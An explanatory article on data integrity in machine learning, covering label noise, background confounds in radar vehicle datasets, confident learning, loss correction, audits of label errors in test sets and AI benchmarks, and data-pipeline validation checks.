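# Data integrity in machine learning: how corrupted, mislabelled and mis-sourced data mislead models

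## What data integrity means for a system that learns

Data integrity in machine learning means that data are unaltered, correctly labelled, current and from the stated source. A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and the resulting program is called a *model*. Faults in the examples therefore become faults in the model, and they can also get into the tests engineers use to judge it. The subject covers ordinary mistakes, such as a truck labelled as a tank, as well as sabotage and lost or false records of where data came from. Intelligence and defence organisations have a particular interest in data integrity because their systems combine satellite pictures, intercepted messages, press reports and social media posts that vary widely in quality.

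### From satellite image to training data and back

A classifier of vehicles in satellite images is a good running example because the makers of one large public dataset described in some detail how they built it. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset of about a million objects in 60 classes, covering more than 1,400 square kilometres of imagery. *cofga* (2021), which describes a rival dataset, gives the number of vehicles in xView as about 280,000.

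The xView team began by collecting imagery. They took the coordinates of mines, ports and airfields from open databases, checked that satellite imagery covered them, searched by hand for the objects they wanted and cut the imagery into squares one kilometre on a side. For some places they could choose between several satellite passes, which let them vary the weather or catch a short-lived construction site. At this stage, an archive picture of an airfield can enter the collection with a recent date, and the image may show no sign that the date is wrong.

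Then people attach the *labels*, the answers that the model should learn to give. In xView, a label is a box around an object plus the name of its class. Each worker covered one general category and named the specific class, such as "utility truck", only when confident. Otherwise the worker wrote "truck", so two identical vehicles could end up with different names. Workers also miss objects. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports fresh annotations of several well-known image datasets, and the number of marked objects rose in every one. During training, a truck that nobody marked is treated as background. *Label noise* is the general term for wrong labels in a dataset, whether random or systematic.

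Cleaning can miss labelling errors and introduce new faults. In xView, experts labelled six squares from each batch and compared the workers' boxes with their own. A batch passed if the workers had found at least 95% of the experts' objects and at least 75% of the workers' boxes matched an expert's box. That standard is reasonable for a million objects, but it allowed a batch to pass with one box in four matching none of the experts' boxes. *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations* (2026) reports 35,931 errors among 1,651,208 annotation elements, or 2.18%, in a railway dataset that people had already checked by hand. One of the automatic rules in that work also flagged a construction vehicle as an error because its raised excavator arm exceeded the expected height. Deleting everything the rule flagged would remove good examples of an unusual vehicle.

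Before training, the xView team cut each square into tiles of 300 by 300 pixels and cropped any box that crossed a tile's edge, so a fragment of a large object kept the label of the whole object. They held some images back for testing. The public release puts 59.2% of the objects in the training set and divides the rest between a test set and a validation set used for tuning. The danger at this stage is that the test set may have the same defects as the training set.

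Once in use, the model processes pictures taken after its training data. New vehicle types appear and sensors change. Such changes in the world or in the incoming data are called *drift*. The model's output may also go into *fusion*, the combining of reports from several sources into one estimate, where a mistaken "tank" counts as one more report. If analysts approve the model's proposals with little checking and engineers train the next version on them, an old mistake becomes a training label, often with no record that a machine produced it. For this reason, *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, holds data fed back into training to the same standard as the original training data.

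Language models go through similar stages with different material. *Pretraining* uses a large *corpus*, or body of documents, and *fine-tuning* then uses a smaller, chosen dataset. In pretraining, the model usually learns to predict the next piece of text, so no labeller is there to catch a false sentence before the model learns from it. Many systems also perform *retrieval*, which means fetching documents when a question arrives and giving them to the model to read. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count eight stages and argue that the word "poisoning" alone is too vague, because an attacker may have corrupted the corpus, the document store, a stored memory or the test.

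### What training minimises

Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th image, $y_i$ for its label and $f_\theta$ for the model, where $\theta$ stands for its *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that fix its behaviour. A *loss* $\ell$ is small when the prediction agrees with the label and large when it does not. Training on $n$ examples looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

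*Engineering Trustworthy AI* (2024) describes this procedure, empirical risk minimisation, as the basis of many current AI systems. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that the engineer wants a low expected loss on new examples but cannot compute it without knowing the distribution they come from. The engineer therefore uses the average loss over the sample to approximate it, assuming that the sample's examples are independent draws from that distribution.

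The formula contains the image and the label, but no term for what the vehicle actually was. Suppose that row 512 of the file pairs a blurred shape with the word "tank". The file is the same whether the shape was a tank or a truck under canvas, so the same minimisation gives the same parameters. A better optimiser cannot change this, because it would receive the same file in both cases.

A small calculation shows where wrong labels pull the model. Take 100 nearly identical pictures of one truck, 30 of which have the label "tank", and suppose the model gives all of them the same probability $p$ of being a tank. With the usual logarithmic loss, the average over these pictures is

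$$L(p) = -0.3\log p - 0.7\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.3$. The best value is the frequency of the label. The true answer, $p = 0$, would have infinite loss. With 60 wrong labels the minimum moves to 0.6, and "tank" becomes the model's first choice.

Large networks have more freedom than this, since they can memorise individual pictures. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. Their network still reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but scored 9.78% on the test images, which is about chance. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, and scored 85.75% on the test. When they corrupted only some of the labels, the training fit stayed perfect while the test error rose steadily with the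 share of bad labels. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the labels are sound. It needn't indicate a problem either, because networks that can fit pure noise still do well on natural data, a puzzle that *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) takes up.

Documents often contradict each other, so if training did not favour truth at all, one might expect language models to be worse than they are. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with small models trained from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov measured the share of probability that a model gave the correct solution, against every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that copied the frequencies in the data would give it 50%. When the errors were random,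 a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0%, and smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, falling below 50% because the wrong answers were shorter.

This is a single-author preprint on artificial problems, and Krestnikov could not establish why models somewhat favoured the truth over a false rule of another design. Still, the partial filtering seems to depend on the errors having no pattern, and a consistent falsehood mostly escapes it.

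### Two meanings of integrity

Security engineers' definition of "integrity" is narrower than the one given at the start. Under the *data integrity* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, data have integrity if nobody has altered them "in an unauthorized manner". *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) distinguishes data integrity, which concerns whether the values have stayed constant, from "correctness integrity", which concerns whether the information is accurate, and "source integrity", which concerns whether the source deserves trust. Shirey warns that the term "correctness integrity" is neither well known nor precisely defined.

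Official definitions go beyond the narrow sense of integrity. A statutory US definition that NIST also lists adds authenticity and non-repudiation (a sender cannot later deny having sent something). The broadest definition is in the US intelligence community's lexicon, as NSA quotes it, where integrity is "the degree to which data can be trusted" based on their provenance and their conformance with the rules that govern them. In that lexicon, integrity means the absence of unexpected change only when data are being moved. *Provenance* is the record of where data came from and what people or programs have done to them since.

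A file can be unaltered and still contain false or outdated information. To check for alteration, an engineer computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any bit of the file changes, and compares it with the code on record. If a worker labels a truck as a tank before a curator records the hash, the file will pass every later check with the wrong label in it. A forged photograph will also pass if it was forged before its hash was recorded, and so will a list of a unit's vehicles that was accurate three years ago. A harmless crop, however, changes a photograph's hash even though the content is still true.

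### Sorting the faults

Most faults can be sorted by what is wrong with the record and how it came to be wrong. The table does this for invented cases involving the vehicle classifier.

| What is wrong | Accident | Neglect | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A failed transfer blanks part of an image | Nobody removes images in which cloud hides the vehicles | Someone edits a vehicle out of the picture |
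| Label | A worker clicks "truck" for a bus | Vague instructions let two teams use "utility truck" differently | A bribed worker marks missile launchers as cargo trucks |
| Source | A script writes the wrong satellite's name | A bought-in collection goes into use with no record of its origin | A forged image bears a real supplier's name |
| Date | Software swaps day and month | An old picture of a base stays in use as current | Someone passes off last year's picture as yesterday's |

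The right-hand column includes *data poisoning*, in which an attacker adds or alters training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. In one form, the attacker plants a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the *trigger*.

Shirey counts human inaction as a form of "human error", a category listed alongside hardware faults and tampering. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) gives examples of such inaction from the car industry. Many of the 18 recurring annotation problems in the study are failures of organisation: ambiguous instructions, poor hand-offs between companies, limited review, and labellers who do not know what the data are for.

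The training formula does not include the cause of an error, so a bribed worker's label has the same effect as an identical label from a tired one. The cause still matters because it affects the pattern of the errors. Accidental slips tend to be scattered, whereas a vague instruction or a deliberate attack tends to push many labels in the same direction, which is harder for training to average out, according to Krestnikov's results. Accidental errors are not always scattered, though, since a software bug may corrupt every record in the same way.

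### Why a test from the same source reassures

A test score is an average like the one in the training formula, taken over different rows of the same dataset. It estimates how well the model will do on more data with the same faults. If the labellers called every pickup a utility truck in both the training and test sets, a model that has learned the mistake scores 100% on pickups, while a model that identifies them correctly scores zero.

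A dataset can be faulty even when every record in it is sound. The best-documented case is MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been the standard test for radar recognition since the late 1990s. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, lists as one of its deficiencies that programs score well even with the target absent, because the training and test images share backgrounds. According to *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), this overlap also means that a network that learns the background loses little accuracy on the standard test.

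*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) repeated the experiment with a modern network, which scored 99.1% on whole images. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in both training and test images, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Vehicle type and background happen to be correlated across the collection. None of the twelve cells in the table covers this problem, because the labels may all be right and the files intact. Outsiders cannot trace the cause, since the details of the collection that might explain it are not public.

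A newer dataset has not cured this. The makers of *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) photographed 40 types of civilian vehicle by radar, in several kinds of terrain, with the aim of replacing MSTAR. One of its official test sets comes from a random division of the images, and Shaya points out that neighbouring views of one vehicle are near-duplicates, which a random division puts on both sides. Another official test uses terrain that the network has not seen. Shaya trained networks on the simpler terrain and compared their accuracy there, on held-back images, with their accuracy on the new terrain:

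| What the network receives | Familiar terrain | New terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

On new terrain, the network does better without the background, so the background that raised its score on familiar terrain is now misleading it. Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint, but other networks also collapse on the same change of terrain, with published results ranging from 12.9% to 33.6%.

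The same work includes a case closer to operational use, where a reference library covers most vehicles but lacks a few. Shaya trained networks on 30 vehicle types seen from two radar angles and 10 types seen from only one, then tested them at the angle that the 10 lacked. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, accuracy was 68.6% on the well-covered types and 9.0% on the others. The network assigned 89.5% of the images of those 10 types to one of the 30 it had seen at that angle. An operator who checked the network only on the well-covered types would not discover this problem, and would usually get the wrong name for a vehicle missing from the library.

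## Wrong labels in training and test data

The vehicle labels in Shaya's radar tests may all have been correct. When labels are wrong, the harm depends at least as much on the pattern of the errors as on their number.

### Where wrong labels come from

Some images are too ambiguous to label with certainty. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten well-known test sets and found a shape that might be a potato and a scrawl that is probably a badly drawn "5". A labeller who must choose a label for such an image has to guess, and the guess looks the same in the file as a confident answer.

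Haste is another cause of wrong labels. In the same audit, crowd workers spent an average of 5 seconds on each image, while experts, who looked up unfamiliar classes, spent 67. On the suspect images that both groups saw, they rejected almost the same share of labels (42.2% and 41.4%), but the workers more often accepted the alternative on the screen when the experts decided that neither name fitted.

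Programs also produce labels, for instance by using a review's star rating as the label for its text. A customer who gives a good book one star because the parcel came late creates a wrong label. Northcutt and colleagues found that datasets collected with more automation generally had more errors than carefully curated ones.

The list of categories can also be at fault. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has two classes called "maillot", a kind of swimsuit. It has separate classes for "missile" and "projectile", although a missile is a projectile. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) estimated in *Confident Learning* that 645 pictures of missiles were labelled "projectile". Whether those labels are wrong is partly a matter of convention, as with xView's label "truck" for a utility truck. Lists also go out of date. If a list of vehicle types is older than a new missile launcher,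 labellers have to choose the type the launcher most resembles, and most of them will choose the same one.

### Three models of label noise

Each example has a true class $y^*$ and a label $y$ in the file. A noise model gives the probability of each possible $y$ given $y^*$.

Under *uniform* noise, every label has the same chance $\eta$ of being wrong, and with $m$ classes each of the other labels has probability $\eta/(m-1)$. Under *class-dependent* noise, the probabilities depend on the true class, so trucks may often be labelled "bus" but never "tank". Under *example-dependent* noise, they also depend on the individual picture. The flip probabilities below are invented.

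| Noise | True vehicle | Label "tank" | Label "truck" | Label "bus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, $\eta = 0.1$ | Tank | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| | Truck | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| | Bus | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Class-dependent | Tank | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |
| | Truck | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| | Bus | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Example-dependent | Truck in the open | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| | Truck under a net | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

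Most methods for handling wrong labels assume class-dependent noise, in which the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class. *Confident Learning* defends the assumption with the example of a leopard, which a labeller is more likely to call a jaguar than a bathtub. The assumption is reasonable for classes that look alike, but it ignores the circumstances of each picture. Suppose that one truck in ten is under a net, and that labellers call 60% of the netted trucks tanks but never make that mistake with trucks in the open. A class-dependent table would record only the average, a 6% chance that a truck is labelled "tank". This noise is example-dependent, as is the noise produced by an attacker who picks particular pictures to mislabel.

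### What wrong labels do to a test score

Take a test with two classes in which each label has the same chance $\eta$ of being wrong, whatever the picture shows and whatever the model answers. Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy. The model earns a mark when both it and the label are right. It also earns one when both are wrong, because with only two classes the two wrong answers must be the same. Hence

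$$\text{observed accuracy} = a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\eta .$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $\eta = 0.1$, this gives $0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86$. Wrong test labels alone lower the model's score by nine percentage points, and even a perfect model would score only 0.90.

The formula equals $\eta + a(1-2\eta)$, so label noise multiplies the gap between any two models by $1-2\eta$. If one label in ten is wrong, a five-point lead shrinks to four points. The better model still has the higher expected score as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, but a smaller lead is easier to lose by chance. On tests with many possible answers, a wrong answer will seldom match a wrong label, so the score is close to $a(1-\eta)$.

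All this holds only if the labellers' mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Suppose that 6 of 100 test items have the wrong label. Model A is truly right on 95 items, including those 6. It loses 5 marks for its own errors and 6 for contradicting wrong labels, so it scores 89. Model B is truly right on only 92 items, but it repeats the labellers' mistakes on the 6 mislabelled ones, so it scores 92 + 6 = 98.

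Model B scores nine points higher than A, although A is actually three points better, so an engineer who saw only the scores would choose B. If the same proportion of errors had fallen at random in a two-class test, the formula would give expected scores of 89.6 for A and 87.0 for B. Like the model that had learned to call every pickup a utility truck, B repeats errors in the test labels and is marked correct for them.

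### Why scattered errors do less harm in training

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out how class-dependent errors change the best possible classifier for two classes. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability that a picture like $x$ shows a tank rather than a truck. Let $\rho_{\text{tank}}$ be the chance that a tank gets the label "truck", and $\rho_{\text{truck}}$ the chance that a truck gets the label "tank". The share of "tank" labels on such pictures is then

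$$\tilde p(x) = (1-\rho_{\text{tank}})\,p(x) + \rho_{\text{truck}}\,\big(1-p(x)\big).$$

The best classifier for these labels answers "tank" when $\tilde p(x)$ is above one half. Solving for $p(x)$ gives the condition in terms of the truth:

$$p(x) > \frac{\tfrac12-\rho_{\text{truck}}}{1-\rho_{\text{tank}}-\rho_{\text{truck}}} .$$

If the two flip rates are equal and below one half, the right-hand side is one half, as with perfect labels, so the errors make the data less informative but don't move the boundary between the classes. If 30% of trucks are labelled "tank" and no tanks are labelled "truck", the boundary moves to $0.2/0.7$, or about 0.29, so a picture with a 70% chance of showing a truck is classified as "tank".

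This result applies to unlimited data. With a finite dataset, a large network can still memorise individual wrong labels, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The training algorithm matters too. Natarajan and colleagues note that AdaBoost, an older method that gives more weight to the examples it keeps getting wrong, is very sensitive to label noise.

Example-dependent errors can do more damage than expected from either flip rate, because a network can recognise the kinds of pictures that are likely to be mislabelled. In the invented table, 60% of the netted trucks are labelled "tank". Because the net is visible, the network can learn that a netted truck is a "tank", and more data of the same kind will reinforce this error. Scattered errors have no such cue, so a network can reproduce them only by memorising individual pictures, which is of little use on new ones. Krestnikov's language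 models showed a similar difference between random errors and errors that followed a single false rule.

### Correcting the loss

An engineer who knows the flip rates can alter the loss so that the wrong labels cancel out on average. For a recorded label $y$ and the opposite label $\bar y$, Natarajan and colleagues replace the ordinary loss $\ell$ with

$$\tilde\ell(f,y) = \frac{(1-\rho_{\bar y})\,\ell(f,y) - \rho_{y}\,\ell(f,\bar y)}{1-\rho_{\text{tank}}-\rho_{\text{truck}}} .$$

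The earlier example of 100 nearly identical truck pictures, 30 of them with the label "tank", shows how this works. Here $\rho_{\text{truck}} = 0.3$, and suppose that $\rho_{\text{tank}} = 0$. For a picture with the label "tank", the corrected loss is the same as the ordinary one. For a picture with the label "truck", it is $\big(\ell(\text{truck}) - 0.3\,\ell(\text{tank})\big)/0.7$. The total is

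$$30\,\ell(\text{tank}) + 70\cdot\frac{\ell(\text{truck}) - 0.3\,\ell(\text{tank})}{0.7} = 100\,\ell(\text{truck}),$$

which is what 100 correct labels would have given. Ordinary training settled on a tank probability of 0.3 for these pictures. With the corrected loss the best value is 0, and nobody has had to find out which 30 labels were wrong.

The correction divides by $1-\rho_{\text{tank}}-\rho_{\text{truck}}$, so when both rates are 0.45 it divides by 0.1 and can magnify chance fluctuations in the data about tenfold. For some losses, including the hinge loss of support vector machines (an older type of classifier), the corrected version is also no longer convex, which makes its minimum harder to find.

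A simpler remedy in the same work is to penalise some mistakes more than others. In the truck example, the penalty would be 0.65 for contradicting a "truck" label and 0.35 for contradicting a "tank" label, because only the "tank" labels are in doubt.

Both remedies need the flip rates or a setting that stands in for them. Natarajan and colleagues chose theirs by testing values on held-back data. On an artificial dataset, their methods exceeded 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. However, they had flipped the labels themselves at fixed rates for each class, so the data met the assumption behind the method. In the netted-truck example, a correction for the 6% average would be too strong for trucks in the open and much too weak for those under nets.

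### Confident learning

Loss correction leaves the wrong labels in the dataset. Confident learning is a method for finding them so that people can check or remove them. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang describe the procedure as follows.

1. Split the dataset into parts, usually four. Train a model on three of them and use it to assign class probabilities to the examples in the fourth. Rotate the parts until every example has probabilities from a model that never saw its label.
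2. For each class, take the examples that carry its label and average the probability that the model gave to that class. This average becomes the threshold for the class. Suppose it is 0.8 for trucks.
3. For each example, find the classes whose thresholds its probabilities reach, and take the most probable of them as a guess at the true class. A picture with the label "tank" and a truck probability of 0.85 counts as a probable truck. A picture that reaches no threshold does not count at all.
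4. Enter the counts in a table of given labels against guessed classes, known as the *confident joint*, and scale each row up to the number of examples with that label. If 60 of 100 "tank" pictures count as tanks, 20 as trucks and 20 as nothing, the scaled figures are 75 and 25, and the method estimates 25 wrong labels.
5. Rank the examples, for instance by how far the probability of the given label falls below that of the likeliest alternative. Remove or re-examine as many from the top of the list as the estimate indicates.

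Each class has its own threshold because networks tend to be overconfident about some classes. If the procedure used the class the model rated most probable, it would move too many examples into those classes. Their average probabilities are high, so their thresholds are high too, which offsets the bias. Since a probability only has to fall on the correct side of its threshold, the method still works when the model is fairly inaccurate.

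A proof shows that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. One condition is that the noise is class-dependent. Another is that a tank is more likely than any other vehicle to get the label "tank", and likewise for each other class. With the netted trucks, the model in step 1 would learn the labellers' mistake from three parts of the data and repeat it on the fourth. Its prediction would match the wrong label, so the method would not flag the picture.

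Confident learning also flags correct labels when the image is unusual. In the 2021 audit, reviewers upheld the original labels on a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and on an aeroplane photographed from inside its cockpit. *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations* reports the same problem with an excavator. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning identified in CIFAR-10 did not match well with those that people recognised. This is a reason to have people check the labels it flags.

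### The audit of ten test sets

In their audit, Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to choose which test items people should check. Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged item, with the given label shown beside the model's alternative. The item counted as mislabelled if fewer than three of them thought the given label applied. For the two largest datasets, the workers reviewed only a random sample of the flagged items. ImageNet's official test labels are secret, so the audit used its validation set, which researchers commonly treat as a test set.

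| Dataset | Content | Items | Flagged | Confirmed wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 29,780 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
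| QuickDraw | Doodles | 50,426,266 | 6,825,383 | 1,870 of 2,500 | 10.12% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 7,532 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 732 of 1,000 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 20,371 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The ten error rates average 3.3%. This is a lower bound, because the crowd workers reviewed only flagged items. For ImageNet, experts also reviewed 1,000 unflagged images, one picked at random from each class, and rejected 16% of the labels. Unflagged images make up 89% of the set, so their errors add about 14 points and raise the ImageNet estimate from 6% to about 20%.

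The higher figure, 20%, includes many labels that are incomplete rather than false. More than half of the labels that the experts rejected were on images for which both the given label and another label were correct, and only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a single clear replacement label.

Removing the wrong labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But on the mislabelled images alone, correcting the labels nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

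Some of that reversal is inevitable because a model that repeats a wrong label cannot also give the right one. Some may come from the choice of images. A ResNet-50 flagged ImageNet pictures where its prediction differed from the label, and such pictures probably favour networks built like it. But the larger networks repeated the labellers' mistakes more often, which is how Model B got its score. Northcutt and colleagues could not determine whether the networks had learned these mistakes from the training labels or years of tuning against the same test had selected for them.

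"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" calculates that ResNet-18 would be more accurate than ResNet-50 on the corrected labels if images with a wrong but correctable label made up about 9% of the ImageNet set, instead of the present 2.9%. The original labels would still favour ResNet-50. Many in-house datasets have had less scrutiny than ImageNet and could well exceed that 9% share.

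### Audits of AI benchmarks

In a benchmark for language models, the label is a reference answer or a set of automatic tests. Recent audits of such benchmarks have found error rates far above 3.3%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a set of 500 software-repair tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) covers SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) documents corrections to a collection of very hard mathematics problems. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) checks BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. *UGMathBench* (2025), a set of undergraduate mathematics exercises, includes its own small error analysis.

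The audits chose their items in very different ways:

| Benchmark | Items under review | Judged faulty | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, which the model o3 did not solve consistently | 59.4% of the 138 | At least 16.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731, which an automatic filter had flagged | 200 or 249, depending on the reviewers | At least 27.4% or 34.1% |
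| UGMathBench | 300 versions of 100 problems, each of which o1-mini had failed at least once | 19 | About 2.7% |
| FrontierMath | The whole set of 350, with AI assistance | 147 | 42% |
| BIRD | 200 picked at random | 68 | About 34% |

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI picked because o3 had failed to solve them reliably in 64 attempts. Choosing tasks this way favours faulty ones, since a test that rejects correct solutions makes a task hard to pass. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the error rate for the whole set would be 82 in 500, or 16.4%. Some of them may also be faulty, because a test that accepts wrong solutions makes a task look easy, and a sample of hard tasks would miss it. UGMathBench similarly reports faults in 6.3% of a sample drawn from problems that a model had failed, and scales the figure down to about 2.7% for the full set.

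An automatic filter first screened the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and the 445 that passed got no further review. If one in ten of those were broken, the total share of broken tasks would rise by about six percentage points. Of the tasks the filter flagged, software agents working with a researcher judged 200 broken, while experienced engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark five months after making it.

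Most of the faults in these two benchmarks come from how they were built. The tasks are real changes to software projects, and programmers often wrote the tests to check one particular change. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs, but the description covers only one. These faults remained even though three experts had reviewed every task when OpenAI put the set together in 2024.

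Faulty tests can also raise scores. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI estimates that only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so at least one task in ten must be both broken and passed. Some tests are too lenient and accept an incomplete fix. In other cases, a model may guess a requirement that the task description omits. In SWE-bench Verified, the published solution, which revealed the omitted requirement, was sometimes in the model's training data.

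The errors in FrontierMath had a more uniform effect. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure had risen to 42% by 12 June, when a new version came out with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. A flawless solver would have scored 58% on the old version if it had lost a mark for every problem with an error. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores were higher across the board on the corrected set and that the ranking of models was similar.

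The formula for tests with many possible answers would predict this. When a problem takes experts hours, a model is unlikely to reach the same wrong answer as the problem's author, so a faulty answer key lowers all capable models' scores by about the same amount. An error in the question can have the same effect. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records one public problem with an error in its statement. Several models had correctly solved the problem as written, but their answer apparently didn't match the one on file.

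BIRD's rankings are much less secure. Zhou and colleagues drew their 200 tasks at random, so the 34% error rate applies to the whole set, give or take about seven points. They built an automatic auditor to check the rest. Several language models from different developers each write their own query for a task, and if their results agree with one another but not with the reference answer, the auditor flags the reference as suspect. If four models were each right 65% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would all be wrong in only 1.5% of cases. But language models learn from similar text and probably share some mistakes, so the auditor also checks the structure of the queries and estimates which model is reliable on which type of query. It estimates error rates of 37% for BIRD and 27% for Spider, an older benchmark of the same kind.

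Other audits of these two benchmarks have reported error rates from 7% to over 50%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this range to differences in method and in what counts as an error. The top systems on BIRD are only one to three points apart, and Zhou and colleagues calculate that, with 37% of the answers wrong, a gap of up to about five points means little and the leading system can't be reliably distinguished from the next 20. An earlier audit found that correcting the answers moved some systems by as many as nine places in the ranking. The BIRD team had released an expert revision of the answers in November 2025, but it left 47 of the 68 errors in the random sample unchanged.

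## Accidental corruption: pipeline faults, leakage, drift and machine-generated data

A reviewer can check a doubtful label against the picture, but cannot detect many accidental faults this way. Either software altered the data after anyone last looked at them, or the data were sound when collected and the world has since changed.

### Faults in the pipeline

A *pipeline* is the chain of programs that carries data from their source to the model. Suppose the vehicle classifier receives three numbers with each picture: the vehicle's length, its speed measured by radar, and the hour of the satellite pass. Engineers call such input values *features*.

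A supplier updates its software and starts reporting lengths in feet, so a 7-metre truck is recorded as 23. The radar has no speed for one vehicle in ten, and a program fills the gap with zero, so the model treats the vehicle as parked. The training program computes the hour in local time, but the live system, built by a different team, uses universal time. Engineers call the last fault *training-serving skew*, because the same feature means different things in training and in use.

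None of these faults makes the software crash, and the model returns an answer for any number it receives. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, give an example from Google's experience in which a routine code cleanup leaves one feature stuck at −1 for part of the traffic. The model still returns answers for that traffic, but they are less accurate. The pipeline stores live inputs for retraining, and the training program accepts −1 as an ordinary whole number, so the next model learns from the bad values.

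### Schema checks and distribution tests

Google responded with a system that checks each batch of data before a model trains on it. Engineers keep a *schema*, which records each feature's type, whether it may be missing and which values it may take. The system drafts the schema from an existing batch and the engineers correct it. When a later batch does not match the schema, they decide whether the data are wrong or the schema is out of date.

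A rule that lengths must lie between 1 and 20 metres would stop the truck with a length of 23. It would let through a 4.5-metre car that arrives as 15. Catching that error requires a look at the whole batch, and for features with categories the system compares each category's share in the new batch with its share in a reference batch. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two shares of category $i$, the measure is the largest difference:

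$$d_\infty(p,q) = \max_i |p_i - q_i| .$$

Suppose 70% of the vehicles in the training data were trucks and 30% were buses, and a new batch is split 50/50. Both shares have moved by 0.2, so the largest difference is 0.2. An alarm threshold of 0.1 would stop the batch, and one of 0.25 would let it pass.

The threshold is the biggest change in any one share that the team will tolerate. A standard significance test instead measures whether a difference could be due to chance, and in a very large batch chance can explain only tiny differences. Among a million pictures, a rise in the truck share from 70% to 70.2% is more than four standard deviations, though it hardly matters. In a batch of only 100 pictures, the truck share varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, so a threshold of 0.1 would raise a false alarm for about one sound batch in fifty.

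The largest change in any category's share can also be small when many records are wrong. If 40 vehicle types each make up 2.5% of the records, and a software fault renames each of 20 types as a different one of the other 20, half the records will have the wrong type, but no type's share will change by more than 2.5 percentage points.

Google's system therefore also pairs up records of the same event from the training data and the live system, and compares their features one by one. The three checks catch different faults:

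| Fault | Schema | Distribution test | Record-by-record comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in feet | Catches only impossible lengths | Catches it if enough records change | Catches it if the training path still uses metres |
| Zero for a missing speed | Misses it, since zero is a valid speed | Catches it if gaps suddenly become common | Misses it if both programs fill gaps with zeros |
| Local time against universal time | Misses it, since every hour is valid | Catches it if pictures cluster at certain hours | Catches it |

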